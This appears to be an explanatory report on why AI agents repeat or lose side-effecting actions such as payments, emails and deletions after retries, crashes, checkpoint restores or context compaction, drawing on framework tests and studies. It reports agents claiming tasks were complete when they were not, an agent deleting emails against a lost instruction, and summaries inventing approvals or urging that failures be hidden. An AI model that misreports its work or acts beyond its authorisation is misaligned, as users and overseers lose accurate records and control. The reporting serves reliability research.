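# Duplicate and lost actions by AI agents that cannot tell whether they already acted

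## What does it mean for an agent not to know whether it already acted?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly prompting a language model for the next step. Many of these steps have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as charging an account, sending an email or deleting a file. These changes remain whatever happens to the program afterwards. An agent may be unable to tell, from the information it has, whether it has already made such a change. If it acts again, it may repeat the change, and if it doesn't, the change may never be made.

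An agent may not know whether it already acted because it sent a request and never received a reply. In other cases the agent had the information and lost it because the program crashed, someone returned it to an earlier saved state (a checkpoint restore), or software replaced its long history with a shorter summary (compaction). Decision theorists call this kind of loss imperfect recall. Engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines cooperate over a network, have dealt with missing replies for decades.

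Suppose a company tells an agent to pay a supplier's $500 invoice, email the supplier to confirm the payment, and delete the draft invoice file. The task is easy as long as every reply arrives.

### The loop and its records

A language model only produces text, so something else has to do the paying. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract: the model writes a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model. The structured request is a tool call. The software that runs the tool calls, keeps the history and handles errors is the harness. For the payment, one round of the loop runs as follows:

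1. The harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work with at this step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model answers with a tool call: pay $500 to this supplier for this invoice.
3. The harness sends the request over the network to the payment service.
4. The service makes the charge and returns an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that it carried out the request.
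5. The harness adds the acknowledgement to the context and calls the model again.

In the next round the model reads the acknowledgement and moves on to the email, then to the file. When it answers without a tool call, the harness shows that answer to the user and waits for the next message. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write this loop out as an algorithm and report the same core design in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. In their algorithm, the model's own answers go into the context along with the tool results. The model remembers only what is in the context, so an agent remembers paying the invoice only if the text it is about to read includes a record of the payment.

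A record of the payment can sit in the context, in the harness's storage, or in the payment service's database. The harness's storage often holds much more than the context. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents commonly keep a full transcript while the model works from a shortened version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted system that keeps a log of every event in the session outside both the model's context and the harness, so the log survives when the harness crashes.

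Nothing keeps the service's database, the harness's log and the agent's context consistent. The service may have recorded a $500 charge while the log and the context both show a timeout. The log may still contain the acknowledgement after compaction has dropped it from the context. Or the context may include "I have paid the invoice" when the service never received a request. Only the database records the charge itself, since the log and the context hold messages about it.

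*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines this gap formally. It describes a tool call by the action *a*, the response *r*, and the state of the world before and after, *S* and *S′*. A tool is atomic if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. The paper argues that most agent frameworks treat every tool as atomic. Real services often are not, so the response channel (what the agent sees) may not match the effect channel (what happened on the server), even when the agent and the tool each work correctly. The natural fix is to query the service directly, but many services keep several copies of their data, and a query sent right after a change may reach a copy that has not yet been updated.

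### A payment whose reply never comes

The agent emits the tool call for the $500. The harness sends it, waits thirty seconds, gets no reply, and writes into the context that the request timed out. Ding and Freedman, in *RPCs and Failure*, a lecture for Princeton's course on distributed systems, list what may have gone wrong: the network dropped a message, the server crashed, or the server or the network was just slow. These can all look the same to the sender. People watching the same channel can't see any more than the model can. Anthropic reports that in an earlier design of its hosted agents, a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead machine all looked the same to its engineers.

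The outcome of the request matters to the supplier, but the cause hardly does. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes five hidden outcomes. The table applies them to the invoice, assuming that the payment service cannot recognise a repeated request.

| What became of the request | If the agent sends it once more | If the agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The supplier gets $500 | The supplier gets nothing |
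| Executed, but the reply went missing | $1,000 | $500 |
| Still on its way, and executes later (a late commit) | $1,000, once the first request lands | $500, after a delay |
| Partly executed | Depends on which part went through | The job stays half done |
| Executed twice | $1,500 | $1,000 |

Even a single payment can be partially executed, because one tool call often triggers several changes. The service might debit the account and then fail before it marks the invoice as paid. Double execution usually comes from redelivery, where the network or a queue delivers one request to the service twice. In Li's experiments, the agent then received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to suspect that the request had run twice.

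A timeout on a single request fits the first three rows equally well. Li calls two outcomes *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), meaning that the agent is equally likely to get that response either way, and if every query it makes before the effect becomes visible also returns the same answer. Li then tested whether language models could still tell such outcomes apart, using simulated services and pairs of situations that differed only in whether the timed-out request had gone through. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 such pairs. Two separate runs of the same situation agreed in 82% of cases, so the models' behavior differed no more between the two situations than between repeat runs of the same one.

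An outcome is ambiguous when the result fits both "it happened" and "it did not happen". Many errors are unambiguous. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the payment company's guide for developers, distinguishes errors that occur before execution begins, such as an invalid access key or too many requests in a short time, from a general server error (code 500). According to the guide, developers should treat a general server error as indeterminate because the operation may still have had side effects. A broken connection is equally ambiguous, and reconnecting does not reveal what happened to the original request.

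### Duplicate and lost actions

A duplicate action is any execution beyond the number the task called for. Li counts it even if the agent later compensates for it, since a refunded double charge was still a charge. The request alone doesn't show whether an action is a duplicate, because that depends on the task. If the supplier had sent two invoices for $500 each, two identical payments would be correct. For this reason, Ding and Freedman warn against treating any two requests with the same contents as a repeat.

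Agents rarely flag their duplicate actions. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of those runs the agent described the task as completed in its final report.

A lost action is a required change that never happens. For example, a cautious agent may see a payment request time out, assume the payment went through, and email the supplier a confirmation when no money was sent. An agent can also lose an action without any network trouble, by wrongly believing that it has already acted. Here, "believing" refers to what the agent writes and later reads back.

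Such false beliefs are common among failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on a public benchmark. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action when the records contradicted it, such as an airline refund that did not appear in the database. That is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. In the one domain where a simulated user could check the state independently, the share was far lower, at 3% of failures. On a second benchmark, in which coding agents worked with personal apps, the agent declared success in 76% of the failed runs where it declared a result. Those agents had read data without changing anything and then claimed to be done, so lost replies do not explain that figure.

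*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints about delegated work, found agents misreporting their own actions in 679 reports, or 10.3%. In one, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one untouched, because it wrote the function for that file and never called it. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, separates an action from the agent's later report of it. If an agent reports an unknown outcome as a success, the benchmark counts that as a separate error.

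A false report misleads the agent as well as the user. The harness adds the report to the context, and in later rounds the model treats it as a record of what happened. If the agent has falsely reported that it emailed the supplier, little in its input will prompt it to send the email.

### What a system can guarantee

Distributed computing has standard names for how a system trades duplicates against losses. Under at-most-once delivery, an action may be lost but never repeats. The harness sends the payment request once, and the supplier gets $500 or nothing. At-least-once delivery prevents losses but allows duplicates. The harness keeps sending the request until an acknowledgement arrives, so the supplier gets $500 or a multiple of it.

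The order of two steps can determine which of these a program provides. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, the documentation of a widely used system for passing messages between programs, describes a program that works through a queue and saves its position. If the program crashes between the two steps, its replacement skips the work if the position was saved first, or repeats it if the work was done first. An agent faces the same choice when it can note "invoice paid" either before or after it pays.

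The company wants an exactly-once effect, meaning that the outside change happens once, however many attempts the agent makes. If the harness sends the payment request three times, the supplier should still get only $500. One way to achieve this is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but adding $500 to the supplier's balance is not, because each repeat adds another $500.

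Any such arrangement is limited once an action has effects outside the records. Ding and Freedman give the example of a cash machine that crashes immediately before or after dispensing $100. The machine dispenses the notes and logs that it did so in separate steps, so after restarting it cannot determine whether it already dispensed them.

### Why the three actions differ

The payment is the most dangerous of the three actions to repeat, but it is also the best protected. The payment processors Stripe and Adyen accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can detect a repeat and avoid executing it again.

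Email usually lacks this, and has long had trouble with duplicates. When one mail server passes a message to another, it ends the text with a line containing a single dot and waits for confirmation. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, showed that if the connection breaks after the receiving server has accepted the message but before the confirmation arrives, both servers hold a copy and will try to deliver it. Receiving servers at the time often spent minutes processing a message before confirming it, and Partridge thought this gap might be the second leading cause of duplicate mail on the Internet. Bernstein, in *How the client transfers mail*, describes the same sequence and says the recipient ends up with two copies.

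An agent normally sends email through a commercial service, where the same gap appears. On Mailgun's *Add support for idempotent requests to the API*, a feature request page for the email service, one customer reported that connection errors had led to repeated attempts almost 50 times in a month, and in many cases to duplicate emails. Some of those emails were payment receipts, which might make a reader fear a second charge. Resend is an exception. According to its *idempotency keys* page, it does not send a second email for a key it has already received in the last 24 hours. A duplicate email is also harder to reverse than a duplicate payment, because the company can ask for a refund of a second $500 but cannot unsend a message the supplier has read.

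Deleting the draft is often harmless to repeat, because the second attempt finds no file and changes nothing. Stripe and Adyen likewise treat deletion requests to their own services as idempotent without an idempotency key. The agent may get a "file not found" error on the second attempt, which it should take as a sign that the draft is already gone. Repeating the deletion does harm only if the file name has been reused. If a colleague saves a new draft under that name between the two attempts, the second deletion destroys it.

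## How do crashes, retries and restored checkpoints cause second attempts?

An agent can pay the same invoice twice even if the model generates only one payment request. The software between the model and the payment service may resend a request, restart a step after a crash, or return the agent to a point before it paid. Many developers build this software on an agent framework, which can save an agent's progress and resume it later. Frameworks differ in how much finished work they repeat when they resume.

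### Retries below the model

A tool usually reaches an outside service through a client library, which is code that handles the network connection. Many client libraries resend a request automatically if no reply arrives. For the invoice, this can lead to the following sequence:

1. The model writes one tool call to pay $500.
2. The client library sends the request, the payment service makes the charge, and the network loses the reply.
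3. The library's time limit passes, so it sends the request again, and the service makes a second charge.
4. The second reply arrives, and the library passes it to the harness as an ordinary success.

The context now shows one tool call and one acknowledgement, so the agent moves on to the email. If the library had reported the timeout instead, the agent could have checked the charge with the payment service before trying again. Li notes that a model can handle a lost acknowledgement by checking carefully, but only if the harness tells the model that something went wrong. Retries at different layers also multiply, so if the library makes up to three attempts and the harness runs a failing tool up to three times, one tool call can produce nine requests.

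Bugs in the harness can have the same effect without any network trouble. *Execute each tool call exactly once during streaming* (2026), a change-log entry for the agent framework Agno, describes a bug that appeared when the model's answer arrived piece by piece. Several tool calls shared a single data structure in memory, and the framework ran the same tool several times. In the forum post *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a developer using a Google interface for live conversation reported identical tool calls that arrived within milliseconds to seconds of each other and created duplicate calendar events. It is unclear whether the model wrote the call twice or Google's software delivered it twice. The developer worked around the problem by ignoring any identical call within about three seconds, which would also discard a second call that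 the user wanted.

### A crash between the payment and its record

Paying the invoice and recording the payment are separate operations, and the program can crash between them. Google's *Resume stopped agents*, from the Agent Development Kit (ADK) documentation, describes an agent that finishes tools A and B but fails while running tool C. When the agent resumes, the framework restores the saved results of A and B and runs C again. If C is the payment, and the service made the charge just before the crash, the agent pays the supplier twice, for a total of $1,000. Google warns developers that tools run at least once and may run more than once, and advises them to add a duplicate check to tools that make purchases.

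How much work an agent repeats after a crash depends on how often its framework saves progress. LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, divides a task into steps. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, it saves only between steps, so a step cancelled halfway runs again on resume. If a single step pays a supplier, sends an email and deletes a draft, a crash during the deletion can cause the agent to repeat all three actions.

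A saved record helps only if the framework uses it when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this on five frameworks, mostly with small workflows that contained no language model. Each step with a side effect incremented a counter kept outside the framework, which showed how many times the step had run.

Khan killed a program running on LangGraph 1.2.9 after the framework had durably saved the result of a finished step. LangGraph ran the step again on resume, although according to its documentation it saves such results to prevent this. A two-step test workflow made five saves, and killing the program after any of the first four led to repeated work.

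A developer could easily miss the problem in another framework, CrewAI 1.15.2. According to its documentation, restoring a checkpoint does not rerun completed work. In Khan's test, the first step finished and the second crashed. After the restore, CrewAI ran the first step again, but it also rebuilt its internal state from the initial values. A counter in that state ended at 11, the correct total for a run without duplicates, while the outside count showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and CrewAI's state would have looked normal.

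A third framework, pydantic-graph 1.107.1, repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, because it could not load its saved file and did not resume. That prevents a duplicate payment, but the supplier never gets the email if the crash comes before it is sent. Khan tested specific versions on specific sequences of events, so the results show that these failures exist but not how often users encounter them.

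### Steps that restart after a human approval

Companies often require a person to approve an action before an agent takes it. The answer may take hours, so the framework saves the agent's state and stops. In LangGraph, the code asks for the answer by calling `interrupt`. LangChain explains in its documentation that when the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts the whole step from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped.

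Suppose a developer writes one step that pays the supplier, asks a manager to approve the confirmation email, and then sends it:

1. The step pays $500 and reaches the request for approval.
2. LangGraph saves its state and stops.
3. The manager approves the email the next morning.
4. LangGraph runs the step from the top, which pays another $500.
5. The step reaches the request for approval again. This time `interrupt` returns the manager's answer immediately, and the email goes out.

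Code can run twice without a crash when a framework resumes a paused step. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a user asked whether it was a mistake to put code before the pause and whether a program could detect that it was resuming. The person who replied said the framework is designed to rerun that code, and advised developers to assume that everything before the pause in the same step will run again. Developers can put work that should happen once in an earlier step, or have the step save a marker and skip the work if the marker already exists.

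Khan's tests support the first suggestion. In LangGraph 1.2.9, a step that finished before the paused step did not run again after the approval. Some earlier 1.1 releases did repeat it, so an agent that behaves correctly on one version may make duplicate payments after an update. In LlamaIndex Workflows, another of the five frameworks, a step that waits for an answer partway through runs again from the start, and its documentation includes a warning about this. Splitting the request and the response into two steps avoided the repeat.

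LangChain also recommends placing side effects after the pause. This prevents duplicates caused by the approval, but not those caused by a crash. If the payment goes through and the step then fails, retrying it can send the payment again.

### Rewinding to an earlier point

Some frameworks let a user return an agent to an earlier checkpoint to undo a mistake or try a different approach. Suppose an agent has paid a supplier's invoice but put the wrong amount in an email about the payment. The user restores a checkpoint from before the agent started and repeats the request with clearer wording. The invoice now looks unpaid to the agent, so it may pay it again.

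Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes how rewinding works in ADK. The framework keeps the undone requests in its log but leaves them out of the model's next input, so the model "effectively forgets" them. If one of those requests led to a payment, the record of it stays in the log, where the model can't see it. Google makes the developer responsible for restoring any outside systems.

Rewinding may not even restore everything on the user's own computer. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a function for rewinding files, but it tracks only changes made with the toolkit's file-editing tools, not changes made through shell commands or changes to files on other machines. If the agent deleted the draft invoice with a shell command, rewinding would not bring it back.

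A user may also return to an approval to change the answer. Khan approved an action in LangGraph 1.2.9, then went back to the same checkpoint and refused it. LangGraph saved the refusal but ignored it and returned the result of the approval. Khan repeated the test with two Claude models, each running as an agent with a tool that had a side effect. In all 80 runs, the tool ran again with the old value even though the second answer was different. This happens because of how LangGraph looks up saved answers, so a more capable model would not have prevented it.

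### The same trigger arriving twice

Many agents start automatically when a message or file arrives. A queue typically holds the incoming items and hands them out to worker programs:

1. The supplier's invoice arrives, and the mail system adds it to the queue.
2. A worker takes the item and starts an agent, which pays the invoice.
3. The worker crashes before it tells the queue that it has finished.
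4. The queue gives the item to another worker, which starts a new agent.

The payment was never in the second agent's context, so the agent sees a new invoice and pays it. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk webhook replay could trigger duplicate inbound processing* (2026) documents a related defect in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can contact through chat services. OpenClaw could process the same incoming message twice, for example after a restart, because it kept no durable record of the messages it had handled. The developers added such a record in version 2026.2.25, and OpenClaw now checks it before acting on a message.

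An approval can also arrive twice, perhaps because a manager clicks a button twice and two servers each handle one click. Khan simulated this by having several programs resume the same paused LangGraph step at once. With two programs, the approved action ran twice in all ten repetitions. With sixteen, it ran sixteen times in all ten repetitions, with both databases Khan tried. LangGraph ignored a second approval that arrived after the step had finished, but while the step was still running, the database showed the approval as unused. If a payment step waits several seconds for a reply, a second click during that time can therefore trigger another payment. Khan prevented this by marking the approval as used in the shared database before the step starts.

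Ignoring every repeated approval would be wrong too, because a user may have rewound the agent to run the step again. Khan proves that if an accidental repeat and a deliberate new request are identical messages, no framework can handle both correctly. The framework has the same information in both cases, so it must act with the same probability *p*. It is then wrong with probability *p* if the repeat is accidental and 1 − *p* if the user wanted another run, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. To avoid this, the message must include something that distinguishes a new request from a repeat.

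### Reports from twelve frameworks

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of problems with tool calls and side effects in 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. The table lists the paper's issue count and main finding for each product.

| Product | Issues | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again on resume |
| CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice; emails go out again |
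| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside systems out of step |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | Repeated function calls |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
| OpenClaw | 6 | An incoming message triggers processing twice |
| Cursor | 4 | Undoing one agent's work reverts the work of others |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents save the same code changes repeatedly |
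| Vercel AI | 1 | Repeated tool calls |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent starts its reply early |
| n8n | 3 | Retries cause repeated charges |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that, of the 12, none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. One of the LangGraph reports, issue 6208 from September 2025, is a request that the framework wait for answers to all of a paused step's questions before rerunning it. According to the paper, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps run again and said that the design makes this hard to fix.

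The counts are weak evidence of which product is safest, since a popular framework has more users to report problems. Some of the issues don't involve a duplicate side effect. The Cursor problem is about undoing too much, and the LiveKit issue that the paper cites is about duplicate requests to the language model, which double the cost of running it. But the table shows that repeated execution happens in more than one company's software.

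### Why the bank did not recognise the second payment

A bank or payment service can often catch a duplicate by its reference number. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this protection still works after a checkpoint restore. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but ran it on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent sent transfers to a simulated bank that compared reference numbers to detect repeats. In the paper's example, the events run as follows:

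1. The framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The model makes up a random reference number and transfers $500.
3. The agent crashes, and the framework restores the checkpoint.
4. The model writes the transfer again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and sends another $500.

All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the 10 trials without one did. The error would not be obvious in the bank's records because the two transfers have different reference numbers and each looks legitimate.

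The paper attributes the failure to existing protections' assumption that a program will send an identical request when it retries. A restored language model writes its request from scratch, and its output can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences in the processors can change which word comes next.

That explanation is only partly specific to language models. An ordinary program that generated a new random reference number after a restart would also get past the bank's check. The usual remedy is to create the number before the first attempt and save it where the restore can't erase it. A language model may also change details such as the wording of the payment description, so comparing the complete requests wouldn't reliably catch the repeat either.

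The experiment was small, with one model, one agent program and simulated services. It had no condition in which the harness supplied the same reference number on both attempts, so it does not show how much of the problem this conventional fix would remove.

Restoring an agent risks a duplicate when the restored state is older than the side effect. Khan had agents built with OpenAI's toolkit make one charge, then restored their saved sessions in a new process. None repeated the charge in 40 runs with each of two models. Those sessions had been saved after the charge and included a record of it, whereas Zheng and colleagues restored their agent to a point before the transfer. Zheng and colleagues also warn that people could exploit such restores deliberately.

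### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. It would disregard details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and focus on those that express the purpose of the call, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

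- **The new call has the same purpose as a logged one.** ACRFence returns the recorded reply without executing the call, which the paper calls a replay. If the agent tries to pay the $500 invoice again under a new reference number, it receives the original acknowledgement and moves on to the email.
- **The new call has a different purpose.** ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. To proceed, the agent must explicitly start a new branch of the task, which the paper calls a fork. This would apply if the restored agent tried to pay a different supplier.
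- **The new call relies on an approval that the agent has already used.** A restored checkpoint can contain a single-use approval from before the agent spent it. ACRFence tells the agent that the approval is no longer valid.

The fork option exists because people often restore an agent so that it can do something different, which it couldn't do if the system always replayed old results.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement or evaluate ACRFence, so its accuracy and the time and computing it needs are unknown. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls. If it treated a repeated payment as new, the company could pay twice. It might also treat a second $500 payment that the company owed as a repeat of the first, and the agent would then receive an acknowledgement for a payment that nobody made. ACRFence also needs the original reply in its log, so it has nothing to return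 if the crash comes after the bank has sent the money but before ACRFence has recorded the result.

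## What happens to the record of actions when an agent's context is summarised or reset?

In a long session, the harness shortens the agent's history to save space, which may remove the record of an invoice the agent has already paid. The agent can then pay it again, even without a crash, a retry or a lost message. A new session usually starts with no history, so the agent knows only what an earlier session saved for it.

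### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tirmazi and colleagues describe how Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, stays within it:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context. Compaction starts when the count passes a threshold somewhat below the limit.
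2. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model, along with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation, and the model works from it in every later step.
4. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with whatever has happened since.

Before summarising, Claude Code tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs. OpenCode can delete the outputs of old tool calls. The acknowledgement of a payment is a tool output, so this pruning can remove it before the model writes any summary. Compaction can also start long before the window is full. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends compacting at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads.

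The full transcript usually stays in storage, but making a fresh summary from it at every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Fable 5, reducing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. In practice, a dropped fact returns only if it also exists somewhere else, such as a file, the payment service's database or a durable log, and the agent or the harness looks there.

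The model also has to write the summary before it is clear which facts it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a problem in communication theory in which Alice sees the history and sends Bob one short message, and Bob must then answer a question that Alice did not know in advance. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob keep his errors below that rate.

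They also tested Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8, with a question much like "have I already paid this invoice?" They put 15,000 web addresses in the context, told the model it would later have to say whether a given address was on the list, and triggered compaction. In three runs, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the full list still in the context, it got 2% wrong.

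The test was harsh. The summaries had less than one bit per address, and by the paper's formula even a perfect method would have got about a quarter of the answers wrong at that length. An agent with three actions to remember has a much easier job, but one that processes thousands of invoices in a session can't rely on a summary to list the ones it has paid.

### Three summaries of one payment

Suppose compaction happens just after the agent tries to pay the $500. The table shows how the wording of the summary could determine what the agent does next.

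| What happened before compaction | What the summary contains | What the agent does next | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call timed out and never reached the payment service | "Paid the invoice. Next: email the supplier." | Sends the email and deletes the draft | Nothing |
| The service acknowledged the payment | "Task: pay the invoice, email the supplier, delete the draft. Invoice details checked." | Pays again | $1,000 |
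| The service made the charge, but the call timed out | "Sent $500 under reference PAY-118. Call timed out, outcome unknown." | Looks up PAY-118, finds the charge and sends the email | $500 |

Neither the agent that pays $1,000 nor the agent that pays nothing has a reason to hesitate. In the first case, the context looks as it might have looked before any payment, a position that decision theorists call absent-mindedness. In the second, the false statement looks like any other note about finished work. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal agents, notes more generally that such errors are silent, that later reasoning builds on them, and that the agent cannot undo them once the original history is gone.

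The summary with the reference works because it also includes the status. If it included only "Payment reference PAY-118", the agent might assume that the payment went through. The summary works only if the service lets the agent look up payments by reference and returns up-to-date results.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) uses nearly the same example for a handoff between two models. A user asks for an invoice to be paid and the receipt sent, and a second model takes over after the payment. The proposed method keeps the user's confirmed choices separate from effects supported by evidence from the service. The second model then only has to send the receipt, and the method treats the task as complete only when live evidence matches.

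### What summaries leave out

Most measurements of summary errors concern instructions or facts, not payments. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that limit how an agent may do its task. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until they said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

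Across a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The length of the history made a large difference. In one set of tool-using sessions, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history approached 100,000.

Completed work may survive compaction better than instructions do, because the model writing the summary is usually prompted to include progress and next steps. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that, on one benchmark, most models kept 92–100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their working memory. A payment status is more like a computed value than a standing instruction, so the 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for it.

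Slipstream is a system that checks summaries for omissions. Normally an agent stops while the model writes the summary. Slipstream lets the agent continue with the full history, then uses another call to a language model to compare the finished summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. If those steps relied on a fact missing from the summary, Slipstream repairs the summary before the agent starts using it. Chen and colleagues found that about 90% of compaction failures in their coding and web-browsing tasks were omissions. Slipstream raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction and cut running time by up to 39.7%.

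After paying the invoice, the agent would next send the confirmation email, which depends on the payment, so a judge could notice that the payment was missing from the summary. The judge would be less likely to notice if the agent did unrelated work and returned to the invoice an hour later. In the coding tasks, 88% of errors first showed up within three steps, and Slipstream can't recover from errors that appear after the summary is in use. The agent also keeps acting while the model summarises, so Slipstream adds the new steps to the end of the summary. Otherwise, an email sent in that interval would be missing.

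### What summaries make up

A summary can also describe things that never happened. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined notes that agents wrote for their own later use. Each simulated task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, so Chu could check the notes against it. The next instance of the agent received only the system prompt and the note, not the user's original request.

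Chu had two Claude models judge the notes. On new tasks, they confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of the notes by one small open-weight model and 2.4% by another. Invented approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. If the judges were correct, these are minimum figures, because a simple program chose which notes they examined and may have missed some.

To test whether the false sentences affected what the agent did, Chu reran each task from the point of compaction with neutral filler in their place. In one case, a colleague had approved a renaming and then withdrawn the approval. The note still listed the approval as valid, and the agent went ahead in two of four runs, but in none once the sentence was replaced. Over two sets of reruns, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool the sets after seeing the results. In a later set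 the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48.

An invented restriction could cause a lost action, because the agent waits for approval it doesn't need. The evidence for this is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original notes and in 119 with the false restrictions replaced, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that explained where requirements come from cut the share of notes containing invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

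Chu also cites an OpenAI report which found that some summaries written during training contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. An instruction to hide failures is close to the mistake in the invoice example, but there seems to be no published count of how often a summary records a timed-out action as completed.

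### How often agents repeat themselves afterwards

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition most directly. It counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. On the CodeGym benchmark, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. All three Gemini models tested both ways also looped more when their history was summarised.

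To isolate the effect of a missing record, the same researchers then made two versions of each of 300 compacted histories, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

But keeping a record did not solve the problem over a whole run. Summaries that included a list of past actions still led to loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, about as often as ordinary summaries did. In a quarter of the runs under compaction, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim. *Same Context, Different Agents* similarly reports that 42% of GPT-5.5's runs on one benchmark reached 100 or more tool calls with compaction, while none did without it.

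Chen and colleagues reduced looping by training the model to prefer the action that eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had been repeating. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while task success stayed about the same. This kind of training might make agents worse at handling payments. An agent that checks a pending payment twice and gets "pending" both times has looped by this definition, even though it was right to check again.

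In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of compaction on agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through tool calls. At 590 points where compaction occurred, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue with either the recent history or the summary. With the summary, the agent made more calls that the apps rejected (about 11 more per 100 on the first action) and repeated more of its earlier calls.

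The study also measured how often agents stopped when they should have. Under the tightest limit, agents with a summary ended the task in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history and 77.2% for agents whose oldest text was deleted. An agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished might well start again and repeat its payments, emails or deletions, though the study did not count such cases.

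None of these figures measures how often agents pay twice. Many of the repeated calls only read information, which is harmless. A second charge might not count as a loop in the DeLoop study, because the service would return a different answer with a new reference number. Inferring a risk of double payments from loops is reasonable, since the model chooses both kinds of call from the same incomplete context, but models may be more careful with payments than with searches.

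In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) test a situation closer to the invoice example. In some of their tasks, one model has already changed an address in a simulated order service, and the model that takes over must report the change and avoid making it again. Given organised notes on decisions and completed actions, six models scored between 81.8 and 96.8 out of 100 on these tasks. The score combines correct reports with correct actions, so it doesn't show how often a model repeated the change. Over all the tasks that involved continuing someone else's work, five of the six models scored higher with the organised notes than with an equally long piece of the recent transcript, and all six scored higher with the full history than with either. This fits Khan's finding that agents with their complete saved session never repeated a charge.

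### Deleting the record on purpose

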